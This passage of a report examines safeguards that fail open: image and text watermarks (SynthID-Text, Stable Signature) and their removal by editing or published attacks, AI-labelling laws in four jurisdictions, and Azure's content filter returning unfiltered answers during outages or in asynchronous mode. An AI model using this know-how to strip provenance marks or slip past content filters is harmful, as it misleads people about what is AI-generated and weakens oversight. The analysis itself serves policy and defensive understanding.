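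Diffusers makes the checker optional. If a developer loads the model without it, the library displays a warning that strongly recommends keeping the filter on in anything open to the public and leaving it off only to study or audit the model. This is better than failing open silently, but only the developer sees the warning, and people who use the developer's website cannot tell that the checker is missing. Several popular programs for running Stable Diffusion at home left it out. Some of their users wanted sexual images, and others were tired of getting black squares in place of harmless pictures.

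An image can lack a watermark without anyone having decided to remove it. According to its documentation, the Diffusers library watermarks images from Stable Diffusion XL (released in 2023) by default if a separate watermarking package is installed, and otherwise adds no watermark. The library fails open because the package is a convenience for developers, and few of them would accept an image generator that wouldn't start without it.

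In November 2022, Stability AI moved part of the protection into training by filtering explicit pictures out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2. Programs that run the model can't skip this filter, because it was applied before training. However, the filter also removed many harmless pictures of people, and Stability AI loosened it in version 2.1 a few weeks later. Users could also train the downloaded model further on any pictures they chose.

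A company that runs Stable Diffusion on its own servers can keep the safety checker and watermark where customers can't access them. Both were easy to drop because Stability AI gave users control of the whole process.

### SynthID-Text: a watermark in the choice of words

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a random number determines which one it picks. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and". The next word could be "overcast" or "grey", and most readers wouldn't care which.

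SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024, uses a secret key to settle such choices. Its method is a knockout tournament, described in *Linguistics-Aware Non-Distortionary LLM Watermarking* (2026). In the basic version:

1. The software combines the key with the last few tokens to get a seed.
2. It draws 2<sup>*m*</sup> candidates for the next token, using the model's own probabilities, so a likely token can appear many times.
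3. The seed and key give every candidate a score of 0 or 1 in each of *m* layers. The scores look random to anyone without the key.
4. The candidates meet in pairs. The higher layer-1 score wins, and a coin toss decides ties. The winners meet again on their layer-2 scores, and so on until one token is left.

To check a text, the detector recomputes the scores with the same key and averages them. It doesn't need to run the language model. The average is about ½ for ordinary text, which was written without the key, and higher for marked text, because watermarking favored high-scoring tokens during generation.

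The size of the difference depends on how much choice the model had. If two different tokens meet in the first round, the winner scores 0 only when both do, so it scores 1 with probability ¾. If both candidates are the same token, the winner scores 1 with probability ½, as in ordinary text. Let *q* be the chance that two draws give the same token. The expected layer-1 score is then

(1 − *q*) · ¾ + *q* · ½ = ¾ − *q*/4.

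If "overcast" and "grey" are equally likely, *q* is ½ and the expected score is 0.625. If only one word is possible, *q* is 1 and the expected score is ½, so that word carries no watermark. Anthropic's example is the title of Newton's *Principia*, where the next word has to be "Mathematica". Code and light proofreading carry a weak watermark because they also leave little choice of words.

Watermarks are hard to detect in short passages. Suppose every token is a choice between two equally likely words, and the detector uses only the first layer. The average score of 200 marked tokens is then about 3.5 standard deviations above chance, which unmarked text rarely reaches by luck. With 25 tokens, it is only 1.25 standard deviations above chance, which unmarked text often reaches.

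Whoever runs the sampling step can leave out the watermark by drawing ordinary random numbers, and the rest of the system still works. Google served watermarked text to some Gemini users and, according to Anthropic, found no significant difference in their ratings. Readers don't notice when the watermark is missing because it doesn't noticeably affect the quality of the text.

The company running a hosted model decides whether to watermark its text. Google first deployed its watermark, SynthID-Text, on Gemini's website and app. *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (2024) tested Gemini 1.5 Flash through the API, the interface for software developers, and found no sign of the watermark, as Google DeepMind's statements had implied. Whether Gemini's text was watermarked could therefore depend on how a person accessed the model.

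According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the company now watermarks text from all its recent models, in its own products and through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, although six older models don't mark text reliably in every configuration. As of October 2026, OpenAI let developers using its API opt in to text watermarks and planned to mark ChatGPT's text in the EU within weeks, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*.

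No company can enforce a sampling watermark on open-weight models. InfoQ's *Major Frontier Model Providers Adopt Watermarking Tech to Comply with EU Regulation* (2026) points out that people who host the weights themselves fully control how the model picks tokens.

### Stable Signature: a watermark in the weights

*The Stable Signature* (2023) describes a watermark for image generators whose weights other people will run. Models like Stable Diffusion generate a compressed version of the picture, which a component called the decoder expands into pixels. Stable Signature retrains only the decoder, so that every picture it produces contains a fixed message.

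The developer first trains an extractor, a network that reads a string of bits from a picture. The developer then adjusts the decoder so that the extractor should read the chosen message from every picture, while each picture should look almost the same as one from the original decoder. The adjustment takes 100 rounds of training on fewer than 500 pictures, or about one minute on a single graphics processor.

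The method's experiments used messages of 48 bits. On an unmarked picture, the extractor should get each bit right about half the time. The chance that it matches at least 41 of the 48 by luck is

(1/2<sup>48</sup>) · Σ<sub>*i*=41</sub><sup>48</sup> C(48, *i*) ≈ 3 × 10<sup>−7</sup>,

or about three in ten million, so a detector can tolerate several damaged bits and still produce almost no false alarms. A developer can also train a separate decoder for each customer, with a different message in each, and trace a picture to the copy that made it. *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025), a survey of such methods, describes protecting the developer's ownership of the model as Stable Signature's primary purpose.

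This watermark is built into the decoder, and without the decoder there is no picture, so users can't skip it the way Stable Diffusion's users skipped theirs. They would have to replace or retrain the decoder, which someone with the weights and some skill can still do. *Stable Signature is Unstable* (Hu et al., 2024) shows that further training can remove the mark while keeping the quality of the pictures. The method also protects only models that never circulated without it. Stable Diffusion's original decoder was already public, so a marked version released later would have competed with an unmarked one that worked equally well.

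Stable Signature therefore makes removing the mark take a modest amount of technical work instead of none. This would stop most casual users, but one skilled person can do the work and share the result.

### A mark needs the right detector

A watermark is useful only to someone with the matching detector. Anthropic's key can show that Claude probably helped write a text, but it can't read a mark from another company's model, even if that company uses the same method. Like a legacy component, a checker with the wrong detector ignores the mark and reports nothing unusual.

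Unrecognised watermarks are harder to notice than unrecognised metadata. An old image viewer that skips a C2PA manifest can still detect that the file contains a block of data it doesn't recognise. A detector for one company's watermark can't distinguish another company's marked picture from an ordinary one, so nothing prompts its software to warn anyone or try a different detector.

Even the right key may not be enough to detect a SynthID-Text watermark reliably. The more advanced SynthID-Text detector is a trained model, and *TextSeal* (2026), which presents a rival watermark, found that it performed much worse on unfamiliar kinds of text. A new model, language or subject could require retraining the detector. The researchers used a simpler weighted average of the scores instead.

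SynthID is the closest thing to a common watermarking system for images and audio. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reported that Google had marked over 100 billion images and videos by May 2026, up from about 10 billion pieces of content a year earlier. OpenAI added SynthID to its images that month and to its audio in July, according to its *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). InfoQ reports that Meta puts its own watermark on images.

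| Company | Invisible watermarks | Who can check for them |
|---|---|---|
| Google | SynthID in images, video, audio and text | Anyone, for images, video and audio |
| OpenAI | SynthID in images and audio, plus a text watermark for some users | Anyone, for images and audio; researchers first, for text |
| Anthropic | A version of SynthID-Text | Approved organisations, such as regulators, news media and fact-checkers |

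Google and OpenAI both use SynthID watermarks, but their detectors recognise different files. According to Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID*, Google's detection website, which the company is opening to everyone, recognises files from Google and from partners including OpenAI, the chip maker NVIDIA and the Korean internet company Kakao, with Apple to follow. OpenAI's tool recognises only OpenAI's signals, so it can miss a picture made with Google's AI that Google's site detects.

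Under an EU code of practice, signatories should make their watermark detectors work together by February 2, 2027. According to the law firm Freshfields, they can comply by routing queries to the right detector through a standard public interface, putting a readable "signpost" in the content that names the detector to use, running a shared detector, or using another method that works as well. A signpost, like the openly documented second watermark proposed for Content Credentials, stops helping once someone removes it.

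Companies also have a reason to keep detectors private. Someone with unlimited checks can keep changing a file until the detector finds nothing. OpenAI limits how many files a customer can check, and its developer guide, *Content provenance*, forbids using repeated queries to remove or evade a watermark. A detector open to every platform would be more useful, but its use would be harder to police.

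According to the same guide, OpenAI's service returns an error rather than a "not detected" result if it can't read a file or is over its limit. It also leaves out checks that don't apply, such as a C2PA check on an audio file. A platform can therefore tell an unmarked file from an unchecked one, but it could still treat both the same way and publish the file without a label.

### How often marks survive

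Ordinary edits can make a text watermark much harder to detect. Rijo reported that OpenAI's detector, when set to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked text, catches about 80% of watermarked 200-token passages, but 17% after someone changes a quarter of the words.

The tournament explains how a modest edit could do so much damage in a scheme like SynthID-Text. Each token's score depends on the tokens before it, so changing one word also spoils the scores of the next few. If the seed uses the previous four tokens, a score survives only if five tokens in a row are unchanged. With a quarter of tokens changed at random, that happens with probability

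0.75<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.24.

In the 200-token example above, the signal would fall from 3.5 standard deviations to about 0.8. Real edits often cluster in a few sentences, which would weaken the signal less than the same number of changes spread evenly. Anthropic gives no rates for its own watermark but expects it to partly survive light editing and to disappear if someone replaces every word. InfoQ adds that translation and paraphrasing by another model greatly weaken text watermarks.

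Image watermarks survive routine processing much better, because their designers train them to withstand it. *The Stable Signature* reports identifying more than 90% of pictures cropped to a tenth of their area, with a false alarm rate below one in a million. A website that shrinks or compresses a picture may therefore delete the manifest but leave the watermark readable, which is why OpenAI uses both.

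Kassis and Hengartner (2025) built UnMarker, an attack that removes image watermarks without access to the detector or knowledge of the watermark. The best detection rate fell to 43% for the most resistant type of scheme they tested, which alters the structure of the picture as well as its fine detail. In a 2024 competition at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, teams tried to remove watermarks without visibly harming the pictures. The winners, Shamshad and colleagues, reported removing 95.7% of the watermarks. Most of the watermarks in this research came from academic papers, so commercial ones like SynthID may be harder or easier to remove.

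Watermarks are harder to defeat than browsers' revocation checks were, because removing a watermark takes more work than blocking a message. But the attacker needs to remove it only once, and can do so in private before posting the file.

Removal has also become easier for people without technical skills. InfoQ reported that a free program for removing both metadata and text watermarks attracted thousands of endorsements on GitHub, a code-sharing site, within a day of the August 2026 rollout. The endorsements show interest in the program but don't establish that it works. EBU Spotlight, a verification guide from Europe's public broadcasters, similarly describes tools that "claim to" remove SynthID.

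### What a missing watermark says about origin

OpenAI's detection rates allow a rough calculation. Suppose that half of all AI-written passages come from services that mark their text, and that the detector catches 80% of those. It then finds a mark in 40% of AI-written passages and none in the other 60%. It correctly finds no mark in 99% of human-written passages. An empty result therefore multiplies the odds that a passage is AI-written by

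0.60 / 0.99 ≈ 0.61.

A reader who began with even odds would still put the chance of AI authorship at about 38%. If people had changed a quarter of the words in every passage, the multiplier would be 0.92, and the result would barely change the reader's initial estimate.

A positive result is much stronger evidence, multiplying the odds by 0.40 / 0.01 = 40, or by 8.5 after the edits. But a teacher who checks 1,000 human-written essays should still expect about ten false alarms. Even a genuine mark doesn't prove that AI wrote the text. If Claude translates a person's essay, the translation carries a watermark throughout, because Claude chose every word.

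The share of AI content that carries a mark matters more than the quality of the detector. Even a perfect detector would miss everything from open-weight models run without watermarks and from companies that never adopted them, so an attacker doesn't have to defeat SynthID if one of those models is good enough. The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google’s SynthID* argues that OpenAI's marks can keep the company from adding to the problem but do nothing about pictures from less scrupulous sources.

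Defenders of watermarks can reply that most people who use AI are not attackers. They paste text or post pictures unchanged, often without thinking about hiding the source. Text watermarks survive copying and pasting, and image watermarks can survive the resizing that strips metadata, so platforms could label much of this material automatically. People had used the verification feature in Google's Gemini app 50 million times by May 2026, according to PPC Land, which is a clear sign of some demand for checking it.

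This is a good argument for adding watermarks, and it resembles Langley's point that a check that fails open still helps against people who can't make it fail. It justifies labelling content when a detector finds a mark. It doesn't justify a platform treating unmarked content as human-made, which would favour people who removed the mark.

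## Laws that require marking and restrict its removal

Companies can leave marks off AI-generated content without users noticing, but since 2025 several governments have made this illegal. The rules in the European Union, California, China and India all apply to the company that runs the generator, and differ mostly in what they require from the people and platforms that handle a file afterwards.

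### The European Union: duties on generators

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires "providers", who develop an AI system and offer it under their own name, to mark the images, video, audio or text it generates in a form that software can read. "Deployers", who use an AI system professionally, must visibly label deepfakes and some AI-written text on matters of public interest.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how authorities should apply the article, although only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation. Besides applying a mark, the provider must make a detector available. The mark should survive common alterations and deliberate attacks as far as is technically feasible. Providers don't have to record a file's full history.

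Platforms that only pass on other people's content are neither providers nor deployers. The Commission "strongly encouraged" them to preserve marks but cannot fine them under the AI Act for failing to do so. Article 50 contains no general ban on removing marks. A platform that strips Content Credentials from uploads, as all eight platforms did in The Washington Post's test, therefore does not breach Article 50, although other EU laws may apply.

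Authorities can fine providers and deployers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two, so a start-up with a turnover of €5 million would pay at most €150,000. A company can breach the article without intending to, but authorities consider intent when they set the fine.

A voluntary code of practice, published in June 2026, explains in more detail how companies can comply. It generally requires providers to mark content in several layers, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). This is because the Commission has not identified any single technique that meets the Act's standards, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU Finalises Transparency Rules for AI-Generated Content*. A company that does not sign must show that its own measures are adequate, and the Commission expects it to compare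 them with the code. Signing can reduce a fine but does not create a legal presumption that the company complies.

### California: duties on platforms too

California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024 as SB 942, originally covered only AI providers with more than a million monthly users. It required them to put a hidden mark in images, video and audio, offer users a visible label, and provide a free detection tool. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) postponed the act's start from January 1 to August 2, 2026, and added duties for large platforms, sites that host AI models, and camera makers.

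Two more amendments became law on September 30, 2026. SB 1000 (text at CalMatters, 2026) took effect immediately. It removed the user threshold, so the law now covers any generative system publicly accessible in California. It also dropped the visible label, and legislators wrote that conflicting visible and hidden information damages trust. The hidden mark must identify the provider and the system, give the time and date, include a unique identifier, and be permanent or "extraordinarily difficult to remove".

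The second amendment, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026), revised the platform duties that begin on January 1, 2027. The duties apply to social networks, file-sharing sites, search engines and mass messaging services with more than two million monthly users. Platforms must check content for provenance data, tell users if the data identifies the content as AI-generated, and let them inspect the data. They must also not "knowingly strip" this data or a digital signature, as far as is technically feasible.

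The ban expressly covers files that users download from the platform. A company like LinkedIn, which labels images but removes their manifests, may satisfy the duty to inform users but could still violate the ban on stripping.

A platform might argue that its resizing software drops metadata automatically, so the platform does not strip it "knowingly". This argument looks weak, because the platform must check files for provenance data and should know what its software removes. It may have a better defence in arguing that preserving the data is not "technically feasible", since it would have to sign a new manifest for every resized picture. Courts have not tested either argument, because the duty has not yet taken effect.

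The duties to check and display provenance data don't require platforms to keep personal information, and they apply only to data that follows a widely adopted standard. A C2PA manifest should qualify, but a watermark that only its maker can read may not.

The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. If a court counted one violation a day, a year of stripping would cost about $1.8 million, a small sum for a large social network.

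### China and India: visible labels and user declarations

China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content took effect on September 1, 2025. Providers of AI generation services must add a hidden label to the file's metadata, and they must also add a visible label if the content could mislead people. Users who post AI-generated content must declare it.

Platforms have to look for the hidden label and tell viewers what they find. If the label is missing but the user declares that the content is AI-generated, the platform marks it as possibly AI-generated. If the user declares nothing but the platform detects other signs of AI, it marks the content as suspected AI-generated. Platforms therefore keep checking when the label is missing, whereas an ordinary image viewer stops there.

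China also has the broadest ban on removal. Nobody may maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide the required labels, or provide tools that help others do so. The measures set no fines and leave penalties to other laws.

India's amended rules for online intermediaries took effect on February 20, 2026. Services that let people create realistic synthetic audio or video must label it visibly and, where technically feasible, embed permanent metadata with a unique identifier. They must not let users remove the label or the metadata. Social media platforms with at least five million registered users in India must ask uploaders whether content is synthetic, use technical measures to check the answer, and label synthetic content. A platform that knowingly allows violations, or fails to act on them, can lose its legal immunity for what users post.

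| | EU | California | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must add a mark | Providers of generators; deployers label deepfakes and some text | Providers of generators; camera makers from 2028 | Generators; users declare what they post | Services that offer generation tools |
| Who must preserve or read it | Nobody under Article 50; platforms are encouraged to | Large platforms, from January 2027 | Platforms read the hidden label and inform viewers | Large platforms check users' declarations and label content |
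| Is removal prohibited? | No general ban | Yes, for large platforms | Yes, for everyone | Generation services must not enable it |
| Does intent matter? | It affects the fine | Platforms must strip "knowingly" | The ban covers "malicious" removal | Knowledge or failure to act can cost a platform its immunity |
| Penalty | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | $5,000 per violation per day | Set by other laws | Loss of immunity for users' content |

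### One picture under four laws

Suppose someone uses an image app to make a realistic picture of a mayor taking a bribe and posts it on a large social network. All four laws require the app's provider to mark the picture. In the EU and California a hidden mark is enough at this stage, while in China and India the picture should also carry a visible label.

The user then saves the picture and removes the mark. In the EU, a private individual acting for personal reasons has no duty to label the picture. The Commission lists deepfakes that people share on social media in a personal capacity as an example of exempt use. But an advertising agency posting the same picture would have to label it. California's law places no duty on the user. In China, the user must declare the picture and may have broken the ban on malicious removal. In India, the network must ask the user whether the picture is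 synthetic.

When the picture reaches the network, the EU rules only encourage the platform to help viewers recognise it as AI-generated. From January, a Californian platform will have to check for provenance data, but the user has already removed it, and the platform won't have to analyse the picture for other signs of AI. Platforms in China and India must do more, but a user who lies about a convincing picture may still get it past them.

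A person in the EU can check the picture with the provider's detector, but must first suspect that it is AI-generated and know which detector to use. The AI Act requires providers to inform people by the time of "first exposure". For hidden marks, the Commission interprets this as the moment when someone decides to check. In the other three places, people should see a notice on the platform if the mark survived. If someone saves the picture and emails it to a friend, none of the four laws requires the friend's image viewer to look for a mark.

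### Exemptions that work like support for old versions

Marking laws make allowances for existing products, much as browsers did for old versions of TLS. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) gave generators that were on the market before August 2, 2026 until December 2 to start marking. Lawmakers wanted to give providers time to adapt "without disrupting the market". Providers also don't have to mark content their systems generated before August 2.

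California requires camera models first produced for sale in the state from 2028 to embed a hidden mark in photos by default. Older models can keep taking unmarked photos for as long as people use them.

Operators can eventually switch off an old version of TLS, but pictures made before a marking law remain in circulation, so an unmarked picture may have an innocent explanation for decades. Stripping the metadata can also remove the creation date, which makes it easier to pass off a new AI-generated picture as one from before the law.

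#### Open-weight models

Under the Commission's guidelines, a model published on its own is not an AI "system", so Article 50 does not require its publisher to build in a mark, though the Commission encourages it. A company that turns the model into an image app becomes a provider and must mark the output, even if the app is open source. People who run the model for private purposes are exempt from the deployer's labelling duties.

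California tries to close this gap by regulating the sites that distribute models. From January 1, 2027, these sites must not knowingly offer a generative system that doesn't add the required marks. The law doesn't make clear whether a download like the original Stable Diffusion, with its separate watermarking program, would comply. A hosting site would have a stronger case for compliance if the mark were trained into the model's weights, as with Stable Signature.

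California also regulates companies that license a generator and then disable its marking. Until September, the generator's provider had to revoke the licence within 96 hours of discovering this, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). SB 1000 lets the provider send a notice within 72 hours instead. The licensee then has 96 hours to restore the marks or stop using the system, and to report back. If the licensee does neither, the provider must report it to the state's attorney general.

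This procedure applies only when the provider knows that an identifiable licensee has modified the system, and the provider has no duty to investigate. It could work well for a business customer with a signed contract, but it does little about anonymous downloads.

#### Small providers and small platforms

California removed the user threshold from its law, which would have let people get unmarked pictures by using a smaller service. The change also puts a student's public image app under the same marking duty as Google's, though the student can send users to another organisation's verification tool if that tool can read the app's marks.

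The platform duties apply only to platforms above a size threshold, which is two million monthly users in California and five million registered users in India. A file can lose its mark on a smaller site and then reach a large platform without it.

#### "Technically feasible"

The EU, California and India all limit the marking duty to what is technically feasible. The European Commission judges feasibility objectively, by the technology available for that type of content. A company can't call marking infeasible just because it lacks the money or skill, although implementation costs affect how good the mark has to be.

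In practice these clauses let a generator fail open, because the provider may still produce a kind of output unmarked if no feasible method exists for marking it. Banning such output until someone invented a suitable mark would be hard to justify for short texts that leave little room for a watermark. The Commission's guidelines exclude single words, image captions and source code from the marking duty altogether.

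### Objections and the legislators' answers

The main privacy worry is that a required mark could identify the person who made a file, such as the filmmaker in the WITNESS scenario. California's legislators addressed this by excluding anything reasonably capable of being linked to a particular user from the provenance data that platforms must not strip. Verification tools must not display personal information without the consent of the person it describes, and providers can't demand more personal information than they need to comply with the law.

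These limits don't fully protect anonymous speakers. The ban on stripping also covers digital signatures, which the law defines as identifying the user or entity that vouches for the information. A platform may therefore have to keep a signature that names a person. An AI generator's own mark doesn't have to name the user, but it must contain a unique identifier and the time of creation. A provider that kept account logs could match these details to a person, and a court might order it to do so. Anonymity is even weaker in China, where a generator can supply a copy without the visible label if the user asks for one, but must keep records of the request for at least six months.

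Lawmakers were also concerned about cost. California's cut several platform and camera duties from AB 853 shortly before passing it, according to the California Senate's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025). The EU lets providers use a marking method from their model's supplier or a third party, so small firms need not develop their own. Providers remain responsible if the method doesn't meet the standard.

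The hardest objection to answer is that marking laws affect only people who comply. Someone planning a fraud can run a model at home that doesn't mark its output, or remove the mark before posting. Legislators have pointed to the scale of the harm, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026) cites nonconsensual deepfake pornography, scams and political disinformation on large platforms. These harms are good reasons to act, but many of the people who cause them have a strong motive to remove the marks.

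The laws are likely to work better on ordinary users, who mostly post files unchanged. When their files have lacked a label, it has mainly been because the generator added no mark or the platform discarded it. California will soon regulate both generators and platforms, while the EU has regulated only generators.

### Enforcement so far

EU authorities have had the power to enforce Article 50 since August 2, 2026, and anyone can file a complaint. But for generators already on the market, the marking duty had applied for only three days as of December 5, so a fine for their unmarked output would have to concern those three days.

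California's duties on providers have applied for four months. SB 1000 changed them after two months and ended any pending lawsuit over conduct that the amended law allows, such as failing to offer a visible label. The state can't yet bring a case against a platform for stripping marks.

China has had more time to enforce its rules and has focused on the people who post. In February 2026, its internet regulator announced that it had acted against more than 13,000 accounts over unlabelled AI content, and it reported the removal of over 540,000 items. These figures show that the authorities are enforcing the rules, but not what share of unlabelled content they find.

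## Microsoft's content filter: requests that complete when the filter is down

Unlike a missing label, a missing content filter isn't visible in the text a user reads. According to Microsoft's documentation, when the filter can't run on a model sold through Azure, the company's cloud service, Azure still returns the model's answer. It also returns an error message, which the customer's software may or may not read.

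### What the filter checks

An Azure customer's program (the "client") sends a prompt to a model and receives an answer, called a completion. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, as of April 2026, describes classifiers that check both the prompt and the completion for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and rate the text in each category as safe, low, medium or high. For violence, Microsoft's examples include "Thanks, I had a blast! You are the bomb!" as safe and a plan to blow up a hospital as high.

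By default, the filter acts on content rated medium or above, as Zarfati (2023) explained in *Announcing new AI Safety & Responsible AI features in Azure OpenAI Service*. Optional classifiers flag other risks as present or absent. One checks for prompt attacks, in which a user tries to make the model break its rules. Another checks for malicious instructions hidden in documents the model reads, and others check for known text or code, such as song lyrics. Microsoft separately monitors the service for signs of misuse.

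Customers can make the filter stricter or more lenient, but they need Microsoft's approval to turn it off. They could also weaken it by mistake. Microsoft's *Content filtering*, from October 2024, correctly describes the setting that blocks low, medium and high ratings as the strictest. But a June 2026 Microsoft overview gives the label "most restrictive" to the setting that flags only the most severe content. An operator who wanted the strongest filter and trusted that label would choose the weakest one.

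According to the June overview, if an operator gives an agent its own filter settings, they replace those of the underlying model, so an agent with lenient settings is filtered leniently even if the model's settings are strict. Some checks that Microsoft is still testing have no effect on agents, even if the operator adds them.

### An error message inside a successful response

Every response from a web service has a status code. A code of 400 means the service rejected the request, and 200 means success. If Azure's filter blocks a prompt, the client receives a 400 error and no answer. This is hard to miss even with a badly written client, because there is no text to show the user.

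If the filter blocks a completion, the HTTP status code is 200, but the "finish reason" field, which normally records that the model reached the end of its answer, contains "content_filter". If the client isn't streaming the answer as the model writes it, the response usually contains no text. A client that ignored the finish reason would then show an empty answer, so the user would at least see that something had gone wrong.

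An outage is much harder to notice. Microsoft warns on its April 2026 page that if the filter is down or takes too long, "your request still completes without content filtering". The response has the success code, the full text and an ordinary finish reason. The only difference from a filtered answer is an error object inside the filter results, with the message "The contents are not filtered".

| What happened | Status code | What the response contains | What a client that reads only the text shows |
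|---|---|---|---|
| The filter blocked the prompt | 400 | An error | No answer |
| The filter blocked the completion | 200 | The finish reason "content_filter", usually with no text | An empty answer |
| The completion passed the filter | 200 | The text and an ordinary finish reason | The answer |
| The filter did not run | 200 | The text, an ordinary finish reason and an error object | The answer |

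A client that reads only the text skips the error object, as an old image viewer skips a C2PA label, so it can't tell the last two cases apart. Microsoft's best practices include checking for the error object, but a developer who forgets may never notice, because the product works normally without the check.

Even one of Microsoft's own sample programs leaves out the check. In May 2026, Microsoft's content filtering tutorial for .NET, its software development platform, included a program that reports errors, such as a blocked prompt, and prints any other answer without reading the filter results. An earlier version, *Work with OpenAI content filtering in a .NET app*, showed output with the filter's result for each category. Microsoft wrote the sample for trying out the filter, not for a finished product, but developers often start from sample code.

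Microsoft doesn't explain why the filter fails open, but the likely reason is availability. If the filter failed closed, a classifier outage would stop every product that depended on it, including products with little need for a violence filter, such as a program that sorts invoices.

The error object also lets customers choose to fail closed, by having the client discard any answer that arrives with the error. Mail senders that fell back to plain text gave their users no comparable choice. However, like the Diffusers library's warning about a missing safety checker, the error message doesn't reach the person reading the answer.

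### Two names for the same field

The client also has to look for the error in the right field. Microsoft's pages from October 2024 and November 2025 name this field `content_filter_result`, but the April 2026 page names it `content_filter_results`, with an "s". A client that checked for only one of these names could miss an error stored under the other.

*Azure OpenAI Content Filter Result is always content_filter_error* (henry_coding101, January 2025) shows how this could happen. The developer described testing a custom list of banned words on Azure, including a Cantonese term for wrist-cutting that the model had not recognised as sensitive. The filter blocked the term in prompts, but an answer containing it got through.

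The response to that request had both fields. The singular field contained the message "The contents are not filtered", and the plural field was empty. The finish reason was "stop", as for any complete answer, and the filter had checked the prompt normally. A client written to match the April 2026 page would have read the plural field, found no error and displayed the answer.

The empty field would not have looked suspicious either. Microsoft's *Content streaming* explains that filter results can be empty because the customer has not turned on annotations, which are the filter's detailed verdicts, or is using an old version of the API. According to the April 2026 page, a response may also contain no filtering details when everything has passed. Having several innocent explanations for a missing verdict is one of the conditions that make a layer strippable.

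The post doesn't establish that Azure had an outage. henry_coding101 described the error as constant, which could point to a fault in the setup, and no reply identified the cause. The post also can't show how Azure behaves now. In May 2026, Microsoft's setup guide used the plural name for ordinary verdicts, but neither that guide nor the June overview explains what happens when the filter is down, so the April 2026 page appears to be the latest public statement of the rule.

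Developers could avoid the naming problem by having the client look for the filter's ratings instead of an error. With annotations turned on, an answer the filter has checked comes with a rating for each of the four harm categories. A client that rejected any answer missing a rating would catch a missing check whatever Microsoft called the error field. If Microsoft renamed the ratings, the client would reject every answer, but the developer would notice almost immediately.

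### Asynchronous filtering: text before the verdict

The filter also slows answers down. Microsoft estimates in its setup guide that each point where the filter checks text adds about 50 to 100 milliseconds. Users notice delays most when a chatbot streams its answer. In Azure's default streaming mode, the service releases each chunk of text only after it passes the check, so the answer appears in blocks instead of word by word.

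Azure also offers an asynchronous mode, in which the service sends each token as soon as the model produces it and runs the filter in the background. If the filter finds a violation, the service sends a signal and stops the stream. Microsoft guarantees this signal within about 1,000 characters (roughly 170 English words) of the offending text, so a user could read a long paragraph of harmful text before the stream stopped.

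Microsoft illustrates this with a request for the lyrics of "Hey Jude". The client receives the opening of the song one token at a time, with no verdict. The classifier for known text then returns a verdict covering about 990 characters, which reports a match, and the stream ends.

Microsoft recommends that clients in this mode remove flagged text from the screen. This protection again depends on the customer's software, and it can't undo a copy the user has already made or an action another program has already taken. Microsoft also warns that its copyright commitment to customers might not cover material that the filter flags afterwards.

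Azure reports how much of the text the filter has checked. A client could use this to hold back unchecked text, but that would bring back the delay that the asynchronous mode removes. The report could also reveal that the filter had stopped working partway through an answer, since the checked portion would presumably stop growing. A client that waited only for a violation signal would miss the failure, because a clean answer doesn't produce that signal either.

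Microsoft has gradually given more customers access to the asynchronous mode. When Zarfati announced it in 2023, Microsoft planned to limit it to "approved, trusted customers" with certain uses, because harmful text could reach users before the filter caught it. Customers still needed approval in October 2024, but by April 2026 the mode was available to all of them. Microsoft recommends the default mode for public chatbots in regulated industries, and suggests the asynchronous one for internal development tools and creative writing assistants.

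Some developers may choose the asynchronous mode without thinking of it as a safety decision. *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a help page for the AI SDK software toolkit, lists it among the fixes users have reported for answers that arrive slowly and in large chunks. A developer who follows this advice also changes when the filter's results arrive.

Amazon offers a similar choice on Bedrock, its cloud service for AI models. Amazon's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes a default synchronous mode that scans each chunk before releasing it. In asynchronous mode, Bedrock sends chunks immediately, scans them in the background, and blocks the remaining chunks once it finds a problem.

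Bedrock's asynchronous mode also can't mask sensitive information, such as personal details. A customer who turned it on for speed would lose this protection, while the other checks would still run, but late. Microsoft gives a limit of 1,000 characters on how much text can go out before a violation stops it. In its warning about masking, AWS gives no such limit and doesn't explain what happens if a scan fails.

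Asynchronous filtering differs from failing open because the filter still runs and can cut off a long harmful answer. For a short answer, though, the outcome can be the same, because the user may read all of it before the filter returns a result.

### Comparing the two rules with invented numbers

Microsoft's documentation doesn't give a failure rate for the filter, so this example uses invented figures. Suppose a service receives *N* = 1,000,000 requests a day, of which *H* = 100 are harmful. The filter is down for *f* = 0.1% of requests and makes no mistakes when it works.

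If outages are random, harmful requests are as likely as any others to arrive during one. Failing open then lets through

*H* · *f* = 100 × 0.001 = 0.1 harmful requests a day,

or one every ten days. Failing closed stops that request, but also refuses

(*N* − *H*) · *f* = 999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000 harmless requests a day.

Failing closed therefore refuses about 10,000 harmless requests for every harmful one it stops. It is worth doing only if letting one harmful request through does more damage than refusing 10,000 harmless ones. Failing open is clearly better if the harmful request would produce an insulting joke, but if it could help someone commit mass murder, 10,000 refusals would do little damage by comparison.

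The failure rate *f* appears in both results, so it cancels out of the comparison. A more reliable filter reduces the damage under both rules but doesn't change which one is better. That depends on how common harmful requests are and how much damage each kind of mistake does.

The length of each outage can matter too. If requests arrive evenly, an average failure rate of 0.1% could mean 86 seconds of downtime every day or almost nine hours once a year. Both give the same expected number of refusals, but customers could cope with the short outages much more easily than with losing the service for a working day.

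#### When outages are not random

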